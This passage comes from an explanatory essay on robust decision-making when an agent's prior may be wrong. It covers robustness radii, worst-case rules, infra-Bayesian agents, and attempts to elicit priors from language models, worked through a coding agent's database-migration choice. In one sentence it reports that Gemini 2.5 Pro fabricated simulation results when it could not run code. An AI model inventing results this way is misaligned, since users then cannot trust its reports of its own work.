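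Hill also suggests choosing the confidence level according to the stakes, for instance 90 per cent if little is at stake and 99 per cent if a lot is. For 10 failures in 500 migrations, the usual approximation gives a 90 per cent interval of about 1.0 to 3.0 per cent and a 99 per cent interval of about 0.4 to 3.6 per cent. With no tolerance, R fails at both levels because both intervals extend above 2.4 per cent, where T is better. With c = 5, the limit is 3.3 per cent, so R passes at 90 per cent and fails at 99. The approximation is rough with only ten failures, and more exact methods put the upper end of the 90 per cent interval at about 3.3 per cent, so even the pass at 90 per cent is close.

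The separation also means that experts should provide the nested sets, and the person responsible for the consequences should decide how much confidence to demand. For a software agent, that person would be the user or the operator. Some institutions already report confidence separately from probability. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites the international climate assessment, in which the temperature rise from a doubling of carbon dioxide is "very likely" below 5°C, but with only medium confidence. Evidence can also raise confidence without changing an estimate, as *confidence in probabilistic risk assessment* points out. If the agent had data on 4,500 migrations with 90 failures, its estimate would still be 2 per cent, but the nested sets would be narrower.

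A strict Bayesian would reject the starting point. Hill compares two urns of black and white balls. Half the balls in a million draws from the first urn were black, and nobody has drawn from the second. If the probability of black is one half for both, a Bayesian has to be indifferent about which urn to bet on, whatever the stakes. The traditional defence is that anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses for certain. Hill answers that this argument assumes a person would buy and sell a bet at the same price, and that the price per dollar doesn't change with the stakes. An agent can drop both assumptions and still avoid certain losses, as long as it would also accept at low stakes any price it accepts at high stakes.

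A harder objection is that an agent using a range of probabilities can refuse a series of bets that together guarantee a profit. Suppose an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black and at least 20 white ones, so the probability of black is between 10 and 80 per cent. One bet wins $12 million on black and loses $8 million on white, and a second wins $12 million on white and loses $8 million on black. An agent that judges each bet by its lowest expected value across the range refuses both when they are offered separately, though together they would have won $4 million for certain. Hill acknowledges the long debate about such cases, and thinks the Bayesian account's trouble with poor evidence outweighs any advantage it has here.

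Because the radius an agent needs depends on the stakes, a further difficulty arises when it takes many small steps. In Hill's stylised version of the governor's problem, the small bet wins $10,000 if a ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red, and the large bet is exactly a thousand times as big. The governor knows for certain only that at most 1 per cent of the balls are red, while the advisers put it at no more than 1 in 100,000. Using the advisers' figure, the governor values the small bet at $9,989.90. For the large bet, the governor doesn't rely on the advisers and so values it at minus $100,000. But a governor who accepts the small bet a thousand times on the same draw has taken the large one. Similarly, if a coding agent runs a thousand scripts because it trusts one configuration file, the radius it needs for each script depends on the stakes of the whole run.

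## What to do when the best act is fragile

Running the migration script now (R) is the best act under the reference prior, but its radius is only 0.43 per cent. An agent that can't rule out a larger error in that prior can look for more evidence, switch to a more cautious act, pass the choice to a person, or accept some fragility to save costs.

### Checking for a backup first

Most of R's risk comes from the no-backup state, and the agent can check for a backup. Suppose the check reduces utility by 2. The agent runs the script if the check reports a backup and asks a human if it reports none. If the script is correct, the check reports a backup 99 per cent of the time, so the plan's expected utility is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 70 − 2 = 97.7. It is 18.5 with a recoverable fault and 39.5 in the no-backup state, where the check wrongly reports a backup only one time in twenty.

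The plan's expected utility is 90.2, compared with 81.6 for R, and its radius is 16.3 per cent. Testing on a copy (T) is the rival that limits the radius. T's expected utility is 11.0 lower than the plan's, but T can beat the plan by up to 56.5 if there is a recoverable fault, which the backup check doesn't detect. So the check raises both the expected utility and the radius. An agent that only maximised expected utility would accept a loss of up to 10.6 units of utility to run the check, without computing a radius.

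The most informative check isn't always the right one. Suppose the agent could do the dry run instead of the backup check, also for 2 units, then run the script after a pass and test on a copy after a fail. On average, the dry run reduces uncertainty about the state more than the backup check does (0.098 nats against 0.072). But the dry-run plan has an expected utility of only 82.3 and a radius of 0.58 per cent, because a dry run can't detect a missing backup.

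Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, raise a similar concern about scientific experiments. Researchers often design experiments to gain as much information as possible, even when the purpose is to make a decision. Methods that take the decision into account usually assume the model of the outcomes is right, so they can reach a confident decision that a hidden effect would overturn.

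The 16.3 per cent depends on the check's error rates, as does R's radius after a confirmed backup. If the check wrongly reports a backup one time in five, the 16.3 per cent falls to 8.1 per cent. If the agent checks the wrong server, the plan is 2.1 units worse than R.

The dry run becomes more useful once the check has confirmed a backup. Adding it then, for another 2 units, raises the expected utility slightly, to 90.4, and the radius against T to 35.6 per cent. The overall radius is only 7.6 per cent, because the plan without the dry run now has nearly the same expected utility. But the dry run never lowers utility by more than 3 units on average in any state, so an agent with a regret tolerance of 3 can ignore that alternative.

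### Choosing by the worst case

If there is no useful check, the agent can choose a more cautious act. The standard rule is *Γ-maximin*, where Γ is the set of priors in the neighbourhood. The agent finds each act's lowest expected utility under any prior in Γ, and picks the act for which this is highest. At 5 per cent contamination, the lowest expected utility of R is 0.95 × 81.6 − 0.05 × 500 = 52.5.

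| Act | Expected utility under π0 | Lowest expected utility at 5% | Largest expected loss to a rival at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: run now | 81.6 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| T: test on a copy | 79.2 | 78.2 | 3.3 |
| H: ask a human | 70.0 | 70.0 | 12.5 |

Γ-maximin selects T. On average, T does 2.4 units worse than R if the reference prior is right, and 25.7 units better if the worst prior for R is right.

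The last column uses a different rule, *minimax regret*, which picks the act whose largest possible loss relative to another act under the same prior is smallest. Like Γ-maximin, it selects T at 5 per cent contamination, but it switches from R to T later, at 0.88 per cent rather than 0.43 per cent, because it also counts the 20 units that testing loses if the script is correct.

If the backup check is available, the agent needs neither rule at 5 per cent contamination, because the check plan's radius is well above that. The plan is the best act under every prior in the neighbourhood, and its lowest expected utility there is 86.6.

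Γ-maximin can select an act that isn't best under any of the priors. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, gives an example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. A "tails" bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a "mixed" bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a "fixed" bet pays 2.35 either way. Γ-maximin picks the fixed bet, because the mixed bet's expected payoff could be as low as 2.28. But at every probability of heads in the range, either the tails bet or the mixed bet has a higher expected payoff than the fixed bet. An agent could also choose the tails bet at random 20 per cent of the time and the mixed bet otherwise, and average 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

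In larger problems, the act with the best worst case can be hard to find. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* that finding it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. They provide an algorithm that gets within a chosen tolerance of the best worst case. They also warn against the shortcut of finding a prior that is nearly the worst possible and taking the best act under it.

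The shortcut can go wrong with Troffaes's coin. The best available bet is worth least when the probability of heads is 40 per cent, where the tails bet and the mixed bet are both worth 2.4. At 39.9 per cent the tails bet is very slightly better, so the shortcut selects it. But that bet is worth only 1.2 if the probability of heads is really 70 per cent.

### Keeping several acts and letting a person choose

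The agent can keep every act that is best under at least one prior in the neighbourhood (the E-admissible acts) and let a person choose among them. At 5 per cent contamination, it would keep R and T and drop H, which is not best under any prior in the neighbourhood until contamination reaches 47.9 per cent.

Jansen and Rodemann distinguish two meanings of such a shortlist. The acts may be equally good, in which case the person can pick any of them, or they may be incomparable, because the available information doesn't settle which is better. R and T are incomparable, and picking between them by coin toss would mean running the script without a backup check half the time. The person needs to know that the choice depends mainly on whether the probability of a missing backup is above or below about 2.4 per cent.

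In the migration table, asking a human and waiting is H, which is at least 8 units worse than T under every prior in the neighbourhood. So if the agent stops to ask whether to choose R or T, it has in effect taken H, the one act it had ruled out. Asking makes sense only if the person can answer quickly or knows something that the table leaves out.

A shortlist can also be too long to help. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty*, point out that rules that produce shortlists may return every act. One rule they studied, *maximality*, drops an act only if a single rival beats it under every allowed prior, and in their example it drops only one of five acts.

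Some proposed rules let the user cap the length of the shortlist. One of these assumes that the person takes the best-protected act on the shortlist and that an opponent then picks the most damaging rival from outside it. The rule chooses the shortlist that minimizes the resulting expected loss. In the example, the loss is at most 3 with one act on the shortlist, 1.4 with two and 1 with three. The best single act isn't part of the best pair, so one can't build the best shortlist by adding acts one at a time. The limit of 1.4 holds only if the person takes the best-protected act in the pair. With the other act, the loss could be 3.3.

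Troffaes prefers E-admissibility to maximality because maximality can keep an act that a random mixture of other acts beats. The fixed bet on the coin is one such act. Neither shortlist can grow as the set of priors narrows. But Γ-maximin usually returns a single act even if the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, so you can't tell from its output how much the agent knows.

### Weighing stability against cost

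The most stable act may have costs that the utilities leave out. Jansen and Schollmeyer propose a rule that combines an act's stability with a cost for selecting it, where a parameter sets the weight on cost. As the parameter increases, the selected act changes at certain values. The resulting sequence of acts, called a *selection path*, runs from choices driven by stability to choices driven by cost.

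A simple version for the migration could use the contamination need instead of the radius, since at most one act can have a radius above zero unless there is a tie. The agent would pick the act with the lowest sum of contamination need and λ times the minutes of administrator time the act requires.

| Act | Contamination need | Administrator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a backup, then run or ask | 0% | 10 minutes |
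| T: test on a copy | 16.3% | 4 minutes |
| H: ask a human | 47.9% | 15 minutes |
| R: run now | 78.9% | 0 minutes |

The agent chooses the check plan if λ is zero, T if each minute counts for between 2.7 and 15.7 percentage points of contamination, and R if it counts for more. H never has the lowest sum. R requires so much contamination because the check plan is at most 2.3 units worse than R in any state.

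Subtracting the minutes from the utilities gives a different path. When each minute counts for more than 0.86 units, the best act changes from the check plan straight to R, and T is never best. The cost-adjusted rule includes T because it counts stability as well as expected utility. But λ is hard to choose. It has to convert minutes into shares of contamination, and there is no obvious rate for doing so because a contamination need doesn't measure how much the agent stands to lose.

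Jansen and Schollmeyer tried their framework on the six investment strategies, using several sets of beliefs about the economic regimes. They conclude that selecting by robustness refines expected utility, because it allows for errors in the prior. The path shows an investor how much weight costs must have before it is worth giving up a stable strategy for a cheaper one.

### Plans made before the evidence and choices made after it

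Unlike an agent with a single prior, an agent that uses Γ-maximin can't count on its plan still being best after it sees the evidence.

Suppose the agent wants to guard against 20 per cent contamination. Before checking for a backup, it compares two plans for what to do if the check reports one. The plan to run the script has a lowest expected utility of 75.9, and the plan to test on a copy has 75.3, so the agent runs the check intending to run the script. The check reports a backup. The agent then updates every prior in its set and applies Γ-maximin again. Testing on a copy now has a lowest expected utility of 78.6 and running the script has 78.1, so the agent tests on a copy instead.

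The choice changes because the worst prior for testing has changed. Before the check, the worst prior for the plan that includes testing made a missing backup likely. The check has nearly ruled that out, so the worst prior for both acts now makes a recoverable fault likely, and testing does much better under that prior. The agent has therefore run the check and tested anyway, which by its earlier standard was slightly worse than testing without a check. With these numbers, the reversal happens only if ε is between about 19.2 and 20.8 per cent.

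In *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) study a common type of problem, in which a decision-maker has to choose between two treatments using data that can't fully reveal which is better. They show that the robust rule chosen before seeing the data generally differs from the one chosen after. Allowing the decision-maker to randomise doesn't remove this disagreement, although a random choice of treatment can be optimal under either approach for some data.

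Lim argues that the choice made after seeing the data can rest on beliefs the agent never held. In the earlier policy study example, the effect that matters is equally likely to lie between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. If the decision-maker also believes that the effect is zero on average, then approving the policy whatever the data show breaks even under every allowed prior.

Now suppose the study gets the sign of the effect right 90 per cent of the time. After an unfavourable result, the worst case for approval is −2.4, which assumes possible effects of −3 and 3. After a favourable result, the worst case is 0.8, which assumes possible effects of −1 and 1. The two results are equally likely, so approval is now valued at −0.8 on average. That would be right only if the policy did harm on average, which the decision-maker had ruled out.

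Lim therefore treats the choice made before seeing the data as the benchmark. Choosing afterward is justified only if the prior set has the form described earlier, which fixes the total probability of each group of states that the data can't distinguish and lets the probabilities within each group vary independently of the other groups. The backup check can't distinguish a correct script from a recoverable fault, so the agent would have to fix the probability of a missing backup, even though that is the probability that makes R fragile, and vary only the split between the other two states.

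### How a wrong prior adds up over many steps

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, calculated how much a wrong prior can cost an agent that makes many choices and learns from each one. Their main example is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one possible world at random from its current beliefs and takes the act that is best in that world. Over H steps, using the wrong prior changes the total expected reward by at most

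2H² × D × B,

where D is the total variation distance between the wrong prior and the right one, and B is the largest possible gap between the best and worst acts' average rewards. The number of steps appears twice because a wrong prior can change the act at any step, and each changed act can affect the evidence and the rewards that follow. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor for the worst priors.

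Even a small error can therefore matter over a long task. With a distance of 1 per cent, the bound after 10 steps is 2B, a fifth of the most the agent could lose in those steps. After 50 steps, the bound equals the most the agent could lose in 50 steps, so it no longer guarantees anything.

An agent with enough time can usually correct its prior, if the prior gives some probability to the truth. Many tasks end too soon for that. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that an agent facing a series of similar tasks should spend the first few exploring, use the results to estimate the prior, and then rely on it. A coding agent could estimate its prior from the records of past migrations.

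The bound applies only if a small change in beliefs causes a small change in the agent's probability of choosing each act. An agent that always takes the act with the highest expected utility fails this condition because it switches completely from one act to another at the edge of the radius. The switch does little harm in a single decision, since the two acts have nearly equal expected utility there, but it can change what the agent learns next.

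Thompson sampling changes gradually, but it isn't necessarily cautious. In the migration, it would run the script 90 per cent of the time, because R is best whenever the script is correct. It would do so even if losing the database were a thousand times worse.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose models leave out the true world. The theory combines worst-case choice with a different way of updating. The agent averages over ordinary uncertainty but considers the worst case under *Knightian* uncertainty, where it has no grounds to assign probabilities.

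Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agents of this kind for simple repeated choices (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). Each hypothesis consists of a probability distribution, a scale factor and an offset. To value a policy under a hypothesis, the agent multiplies the policy's expected return by the scale factor and adds the offset. It then selects the policy whose lowest value across the hypotheses is highest.

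The offset is there to keep the agent's choices consistent over time. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds the return it expected from them to the offset instead of discarding it. In the migration at 20 per cent contamination, an agent that updated this way would still count the return it had expected if the check found no backup. It would therefore compare the same totals as before, 75.9 and 75.3, and run the script as planned.

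Aryal and colleagues confirmed that an agent with only one hypothesis behaves exactly like a Bayesian one. They then gave the agents two slot machines ("arms"). Each arm's chance of paying out could change at every step, between 30 and 70 per cent for the first and between 40 and 80 per cent for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents did worse in their worst case, but each was certain of one extreme pair of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

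Another test was based on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money if it expects the agent not to take a second box. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but it already knew that accuracy and all the payoffs. The robustness radius applies only when the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act, so it doesn't apply to this kind of problem.

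In the most informative test, one arm paid out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm was also a trap, with a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated whether the world was safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. The Bayesian agents gave risky worlds a probability of either 99 or 1 per cent. *Regret* here is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

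| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Agent's probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, best expected reward | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, best expected reward | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
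| 1% | Bayesian, best expected reward | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.

A Bayesian with the wrong prior gave the truth a probability of 1 per cent, but it could learn that the world was risky only from the catastrophe itself, so the argument that a long future corrects the prior fails here. A coding agent may also discover the risk only after it has deleted a production database.

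An agent could have avoided the trap in this experiment without worst-case choice. The results fit runs of 100 pulls, in which each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 on average and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4. On those figures, a Bayesian agent should avoid the better-paying arm once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4 per cent. At a prior of 1 per cent, choosing that arm has a radius of about 3 per cent. Computing that radius would have warned the agent that its choice was fragile, and a prior of 5 or 50 per cent would have kept it out of the trap.

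These agents also can't yet plan several steps ahead, which Aryal and colleagues leave to future work. Each choice in the experiments is made separately, and the agents consider only a few hypotheses and outcomes.

### The case against worst-case rules

Caution can be wasteful when the prior is roughly right. In the migration, it gives up 2.4 units each time, though that may be worthwhile to avoid an irreversible act. Caution can also stop an agent from learning. In the experiment with changing arms, the infra-Bayesian agent would have stayed with the second arm even if the first had given rewards more often for a long time. That is sensible if an opponent sets the rewards and might be laying a trap, but wasteful if the first arm is simply better.

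For agents with long tasks, the most important objection to Γ-maximin is that it can be inconsistent over time. Troffaes cites the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who argued against Γ-maximin in sequential problems and compared it with E-admissibility. An agent can avoid reversing its choices by keeping to its original plan, as infra-Bayesian agents do, but then its next action can depend on results that didn't happen. If a user asked why the agent ran the script, the answer would depend partly on what the agent would have done if the check had found no backup.

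The choice also depends on ε and on the shape of the neighbourhood. Among the original three acts, Γ-maximin selects R below 0.43 per cent contamination, T from there to 47.9 per cent, and H above that. The exact value of ε hardly matters within the middle range, but the agent still has to judge whether its prior could be wrong by more than 0.43 per cent, which is R's radius. If the agent guards against 5 per cent trimming instead of 5 per cent contamination, R's lowest expected utility is 80.6 and T's is 79.2, so Γ-maximin selects R and the agent runs the script.

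## Why a learned model does not supply the inputs

Calculating each radius so far required four inputs: a list of states, a prior over them, a utility for each act in each state, and an agent that picks the act with the highest expected utility. In the migration example, the table supplied them. A coding agent built on a language model can decide whether to run the same script without anyone writing down these inputs, and researchers have found only partial substitutes for them.

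### What a language model has instead

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and a procedure that uses them to assign a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The software around the model draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. If the resulting text contains a command, the agent runs it.

This procedure doesn't need a list of states. A model can write one on request, but the list may differ between requests and may leave out possibilities that affect what the model does. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, faced this problem when they tested models on a guessing game about animals. Nobody could list every animal, so the model kept a shortlist, which it filtered and extended in each round. They describe this as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating. Revising the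 list this way would also make a radius unstable, because the worst state may change with the list.

A learned model doesn't supply the utilities either. Developers train models to produce outputs that score well, but the score is for a whole output, not for each act in each state, and the trained model doesn't use the score when it acts. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats the assumption that a language model has any particular utility function as strong and hard to justify.

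A model also doesn't necessarily maximise expected utility. Because the software usually draws tokens at random, the same prompt might lead an agent to run the script seven times in ten and test it on a copy the other three. Yamin and colleagues allow for this by studying agents that weigh expected utility against something else, such as staying close to a default policy. In one common version, the *logit* model, the odds of choosing one act over another grow exponentially with the difference in their expected utilities.

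Suppose an agent of this kind chooses only between running the script now (R) and testing it on a copy (T), and picks R 70 per cent of the time under the reference prior. With 1 per cent contamination on the no-backup state, it picks R only 24 per cent of the time. It is equally likely to pick either act at 0.43 per cent contamination, which is R's original radius. The radius still marks the point where R stops being the more likely choice, but the agent's choice probabilities change gradually on both sides of it.

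### Distributions over weights and over text

Language models do involve probabilities, but these are not a prior over the states of a decision.

Some statistical methods give a network's weights a probability distribution, but that distribution is over possible networks, not over facts about the database. Contaminating it by 1 per cent would mean allowing a 1 per cent chance that the agent was running on some other network, which might differ in its grammar or in its assumptions about backups. A deployed model normally has a single set of weights anyway.

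The distribution over text is closer to a belief, but the probability of the words "there is no backup" depends on whether people mention backups in that kind of document and how they would phrase it, as well as on how likely a missing backup is. Many different sentences describe the same state. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions, for which the model's exact probability for each answer could be computed. Even then, these are probabilities of giving an answer, and a model that picks "no backup" 2 per cent of the time in a quiz may act as if the chance of a missing backup were much higher or lower.

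A distribution over text does imply a prior under certain conditions. De Finetti proved that if the order of the items in a sequence does not affect its probability, the sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden quantity from a prior and then generated the items from it. A model that predicts sequences in this way has an implicit prior, even if nobody specified one. For a list of past migrations, each marked "backup" or "no backup", the hidden quantity would be the long-run rate of missing backups.

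That would give the agent a useful prior for the rate among similar migrations, but someone would still have to decide whether this database belongs with them. The theorem also doesn't apply to a typical coding prompt, because shuffling the instructions, file listings and error messages would change their meaning.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes a similar limit on a 2022 result by Xie and colleagues. They showed that an ideal predictor, trained on text from a mixture of simple random processes, learns from the examples in a prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. The result assumes the processes are regular and distinguishable enough, and it doesn't extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

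### Why choices do not reveal the radius

If the inputs aren't visible inside the model, we can't infer them from its choices without a further assumption. Economists have long known this, and the migration example shows why.

We can multiply the prior probability of the no-backup state by 10, rescale the prior to sum to 1, and divide every act's utility in that state by 10.

| | Script correct | Recoverable fault | No backup | Expected utility |
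|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled prior | 76.3% | 6.8% | 16.9% | |
| R: run now | 100 | 20 | −50 | 69.2 |
| T: test on a copy | 80 | 75 | 6 | 67.1 |
| H: ask a human | 70 | 70 | 7 | 59.3 |

Each expected utility is the original divided by 1.18, so the acts rank as before. The same holds for any added act whose utility in the no-backup state is also divided by ten. The two agents' choices still match after they see evidence, because it multiplies both priors by the same likelihoods. They therefore always choose the same act, even though one thinks a missing backup is unlikely and terrible and the other thinks it is fairly likely and merely bad.

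Rescaling the table raises R's radius from 0.43 per cent to 3.5 per cent. In the rescaled table, R's advantage over T is 2.03 and its worst shortfall is 56, so its radius is 2.03/58.03. Rescaling the other way, with a tenth of the probability and ten times the utilities, gives a radius of 0.04 per cent.

A complete record of the agent's choices would narrow down the radius only slightly. For R and T, one could infer from it only the product of the probability and the utility gap in each state, up to a common factor. These products are 18 if the script is correct, −4.4 for a recoverable fault and −11.2 for no backup. The radius is largest when nearly all the prior probability is on the two bad states, divided between them in the ratio 4.4 to 11.2. It then approaches 2.4/18, or 13.3 per cent. Any radius between zero and 13.3 per cent is consistent with the same choices. The choices do determine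 the radius when an act is at least as good as its rivals in every state, because rescaling the states cannot change that, and the radius is therefore 100 per cent.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the general formula. An agent's choices stay the same if its prior is replaced with any other that gives every state some probability, and the utilities in each state are multiplied by the ratio of the old probability to the new. The usual solution assumes that the agent's utility is *state-independent*, meaning a given payment is worth the same to it in every state. Choices among bets then determine a single prior. Leonard Savage, whose theory relies on this assumption, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

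The standard example of how the assumption can fail is a paralysed man who may recover within a year. His wife would value extra money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery reflect both how likely she thinks it is and how much she would value the winnings if he did. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, distinguishes four types of problem that arise when utility depends on the state.

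Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, argues that people want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting choices. This answers some theorists who have said that the problem hardly matters, because either pair of beliefs and utilities predicts the same choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices, for example, wants a forecast, not a prediction of which house the expert will buy. The robustness radius also requires beliefs to be separated from utilities, because it depends on what would happen if the probabilities changed and the utilities did not.

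Tsakas proposes separating them with a *proxy*, a second unknown that the agent has no stake in once the state is known. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which one he got, so her bets on it reveal her beliefs. Suppose these bets imply that he had the placebo with a probability of 1/6 if he recovers and 9/14 if he doesn't. The overall chance of a placebo is one half, so her probability that he recovers must be 30 per cent. A sixth of that, or 5 per cent, is her probability that he got the placebo and recovers. Dividing this by the one-half chance of a placebo gives her probability that he recovers without the drug, which is 10 per cent.

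For a coding agent, the proxy could be whether a log line about the backup is genuine or random noise. The calculation assumes that the agent accepts the stated chance of noise, updates by Bayes' rule and doesn't care about the log line for its own sake. Tsakas suggests that extra data could correct for agents that update differently. A simpler approach is to tell the model what the payoffs are, or at what probability it should act, as Smolin and Wilder did when they inferred beliefs from choices. This helps only if the model adopts the payoffs it is given.

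### Eliciting a prior by repeated prediction

Researchers can also try to elicit a prior through a series of questions instead of inferring it from choices. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. If it answered 80, a program drew a random age between 1 and 80 for the next question. They ran 100 of these chains, each 12 rounds long. If the model updates by Bayes' rule, the influence of the first age fades and the answers come to follow the model's prior for men's lifespans.

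For coin flips, GPT-4's prior favoured coins that nearly always land on the same side, as people's priors do in similar experiments. Zhu and Griffiths also elicited distributions for the arrival of superhuman AI and the founding of a Mars colony. They then tested whether an elicited prior about causes could predict GPT-4's judgements of how strongly a protein affects a gene. When the protein switched the gene on, the elicited prior did only slightly better than a uniform prior, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85. When the protein switched the gene off, the elicited prior had a higher correlation, 0.79 against 0.72, but a slightly larger typical error.

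The method also requires each round's new data to follow the process the model assumes, which researchers have to guess. Suppose an agent assigns a 2 per cent probability to a missing backup and assumes that the backup check wrongly reports a backup 5 per cent of the time. If a researcher generates the reports with an error rate of 20 per cent, the chain converges to 1.6 per cent. That error of 0.4 percentage points is about as large as the increase that would make T better than R. The method can show that GPT-4's prior puts most men's deaths in old age, but it may be too rough for a decision with a radius of 0.43 per cent.

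### Tests of whether in-context learning is Bayesian

The chains reveal a prior only if *in-context learning* (learning from a prompt without changing the weights) is a form of Bayesian inference. Zhu and Griffiths assumed that it is, citing earlier papers. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this assumption in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and rejected it.

Their test relies on the *martingale property*. Suppose a model is given 50 migration records and predicts the next one. If it first generates 25 more records, its prediction will depend on what it generated. Averaged over many such runs, the prediction should equal the original one, because generated records contain no new information. A Bayesian model of data whose order doesn't matter must have this property. If a model lacks it, the theorem about hidden quantities doesn't give that model an implicit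 prior.

Falck and colleagues tested models including GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Given 50 simulated coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a natural-language task about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The largest GPT-3 model did better on the coins than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. This may be because developers had trained the two newer models to follow instructions, a kind of training that coding agents rely on.

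Part of the failure over long runs may come from accumulated error. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of departing from Bayes' rule at each step becomes large over many steps. A 1 per cent chance per step grows to 22 per cent over 25 steps and 63 per cent over 100. They therefore kept most of their tests short and looked for violations too large to be approximation errors.

Later work is more favourable. Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Showing it five answers it had given separately removed most of the drift. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. An agent about to run a script normally acts once, before its probabilities have settled, so the stable distribution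 may not be the one behind its choice.

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models for two kinds of consistency. In the first test, they asked for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers broke the laws of probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the answers failed in almost every comparison. When they asked all the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that persists between chats. An agent that starts a new session for each task may therefore have a different prior in each.

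The second test was a puzzle about invented proteins. The prompt gave the model a prior, the likelihoods and the results of up to six experiments. Without step-by-step reasoning, models updated badly, and their final success rates were at least 30 per cent below those of an exact Bayesian. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact Bayesian on the simpler version. The harder version needed a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but made up simulation results when it had no way to run code. Once it could run code, it came close to the right answer.

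These results show that a model can calculate correctly with a prior it is given, but not that it has one of its own. The animal game is more relevant to that question because the likelihoods came from the model's own judgements. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with them for up to ten questions, but the researchers' procedure had imposed a uniform starting prior. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their beliefs, partly to stay consistent across conversations and partly so that people can inspect them. A coding agent with such a record would have at least one of the missing inputs.

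### The prior a model states and the prior it uses

A model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it relies on when it makes predictions. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, compared the two for medical tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's measurements. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo 100 differently worded task descriptions and asked how strongly each measurement should affect the prediction and how uncertain each estimate was. They combined the answers into the model's stated prior.

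To find the prior the model used, they told it to predict as if it were a linear formula, gave it random inputs and worked out which formula best fitted its predictions. Repeating this many times produced a second distribution. The difference between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections.

The priors that the model used were often centred near zero, as they would be if it had little information about which measurements mattered. Capstick and colleagues suspect that it had more information than it could use when predicting. In a study of people with dementia, a simple statistical model that started from its stated priors became accurate at detecting infections over six months earlier than one that started from an uninformative prior. A stated prior can therefore be informative about the world without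 matching the prior that the model uses. If a coding agent's stated prior differs in the same way from the one it acts on, a radius computed from the stated prior does not measure how robust the agent's own decision is.

They also checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo updated its own prior by Bayes' rule when given examples. They could check this on only two of the five datasets, where its predictions stayed close to linear. The model roughly followed the rule on the diabetes data but not on the heart disease data.

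### Comparing stated beliefs with decisions

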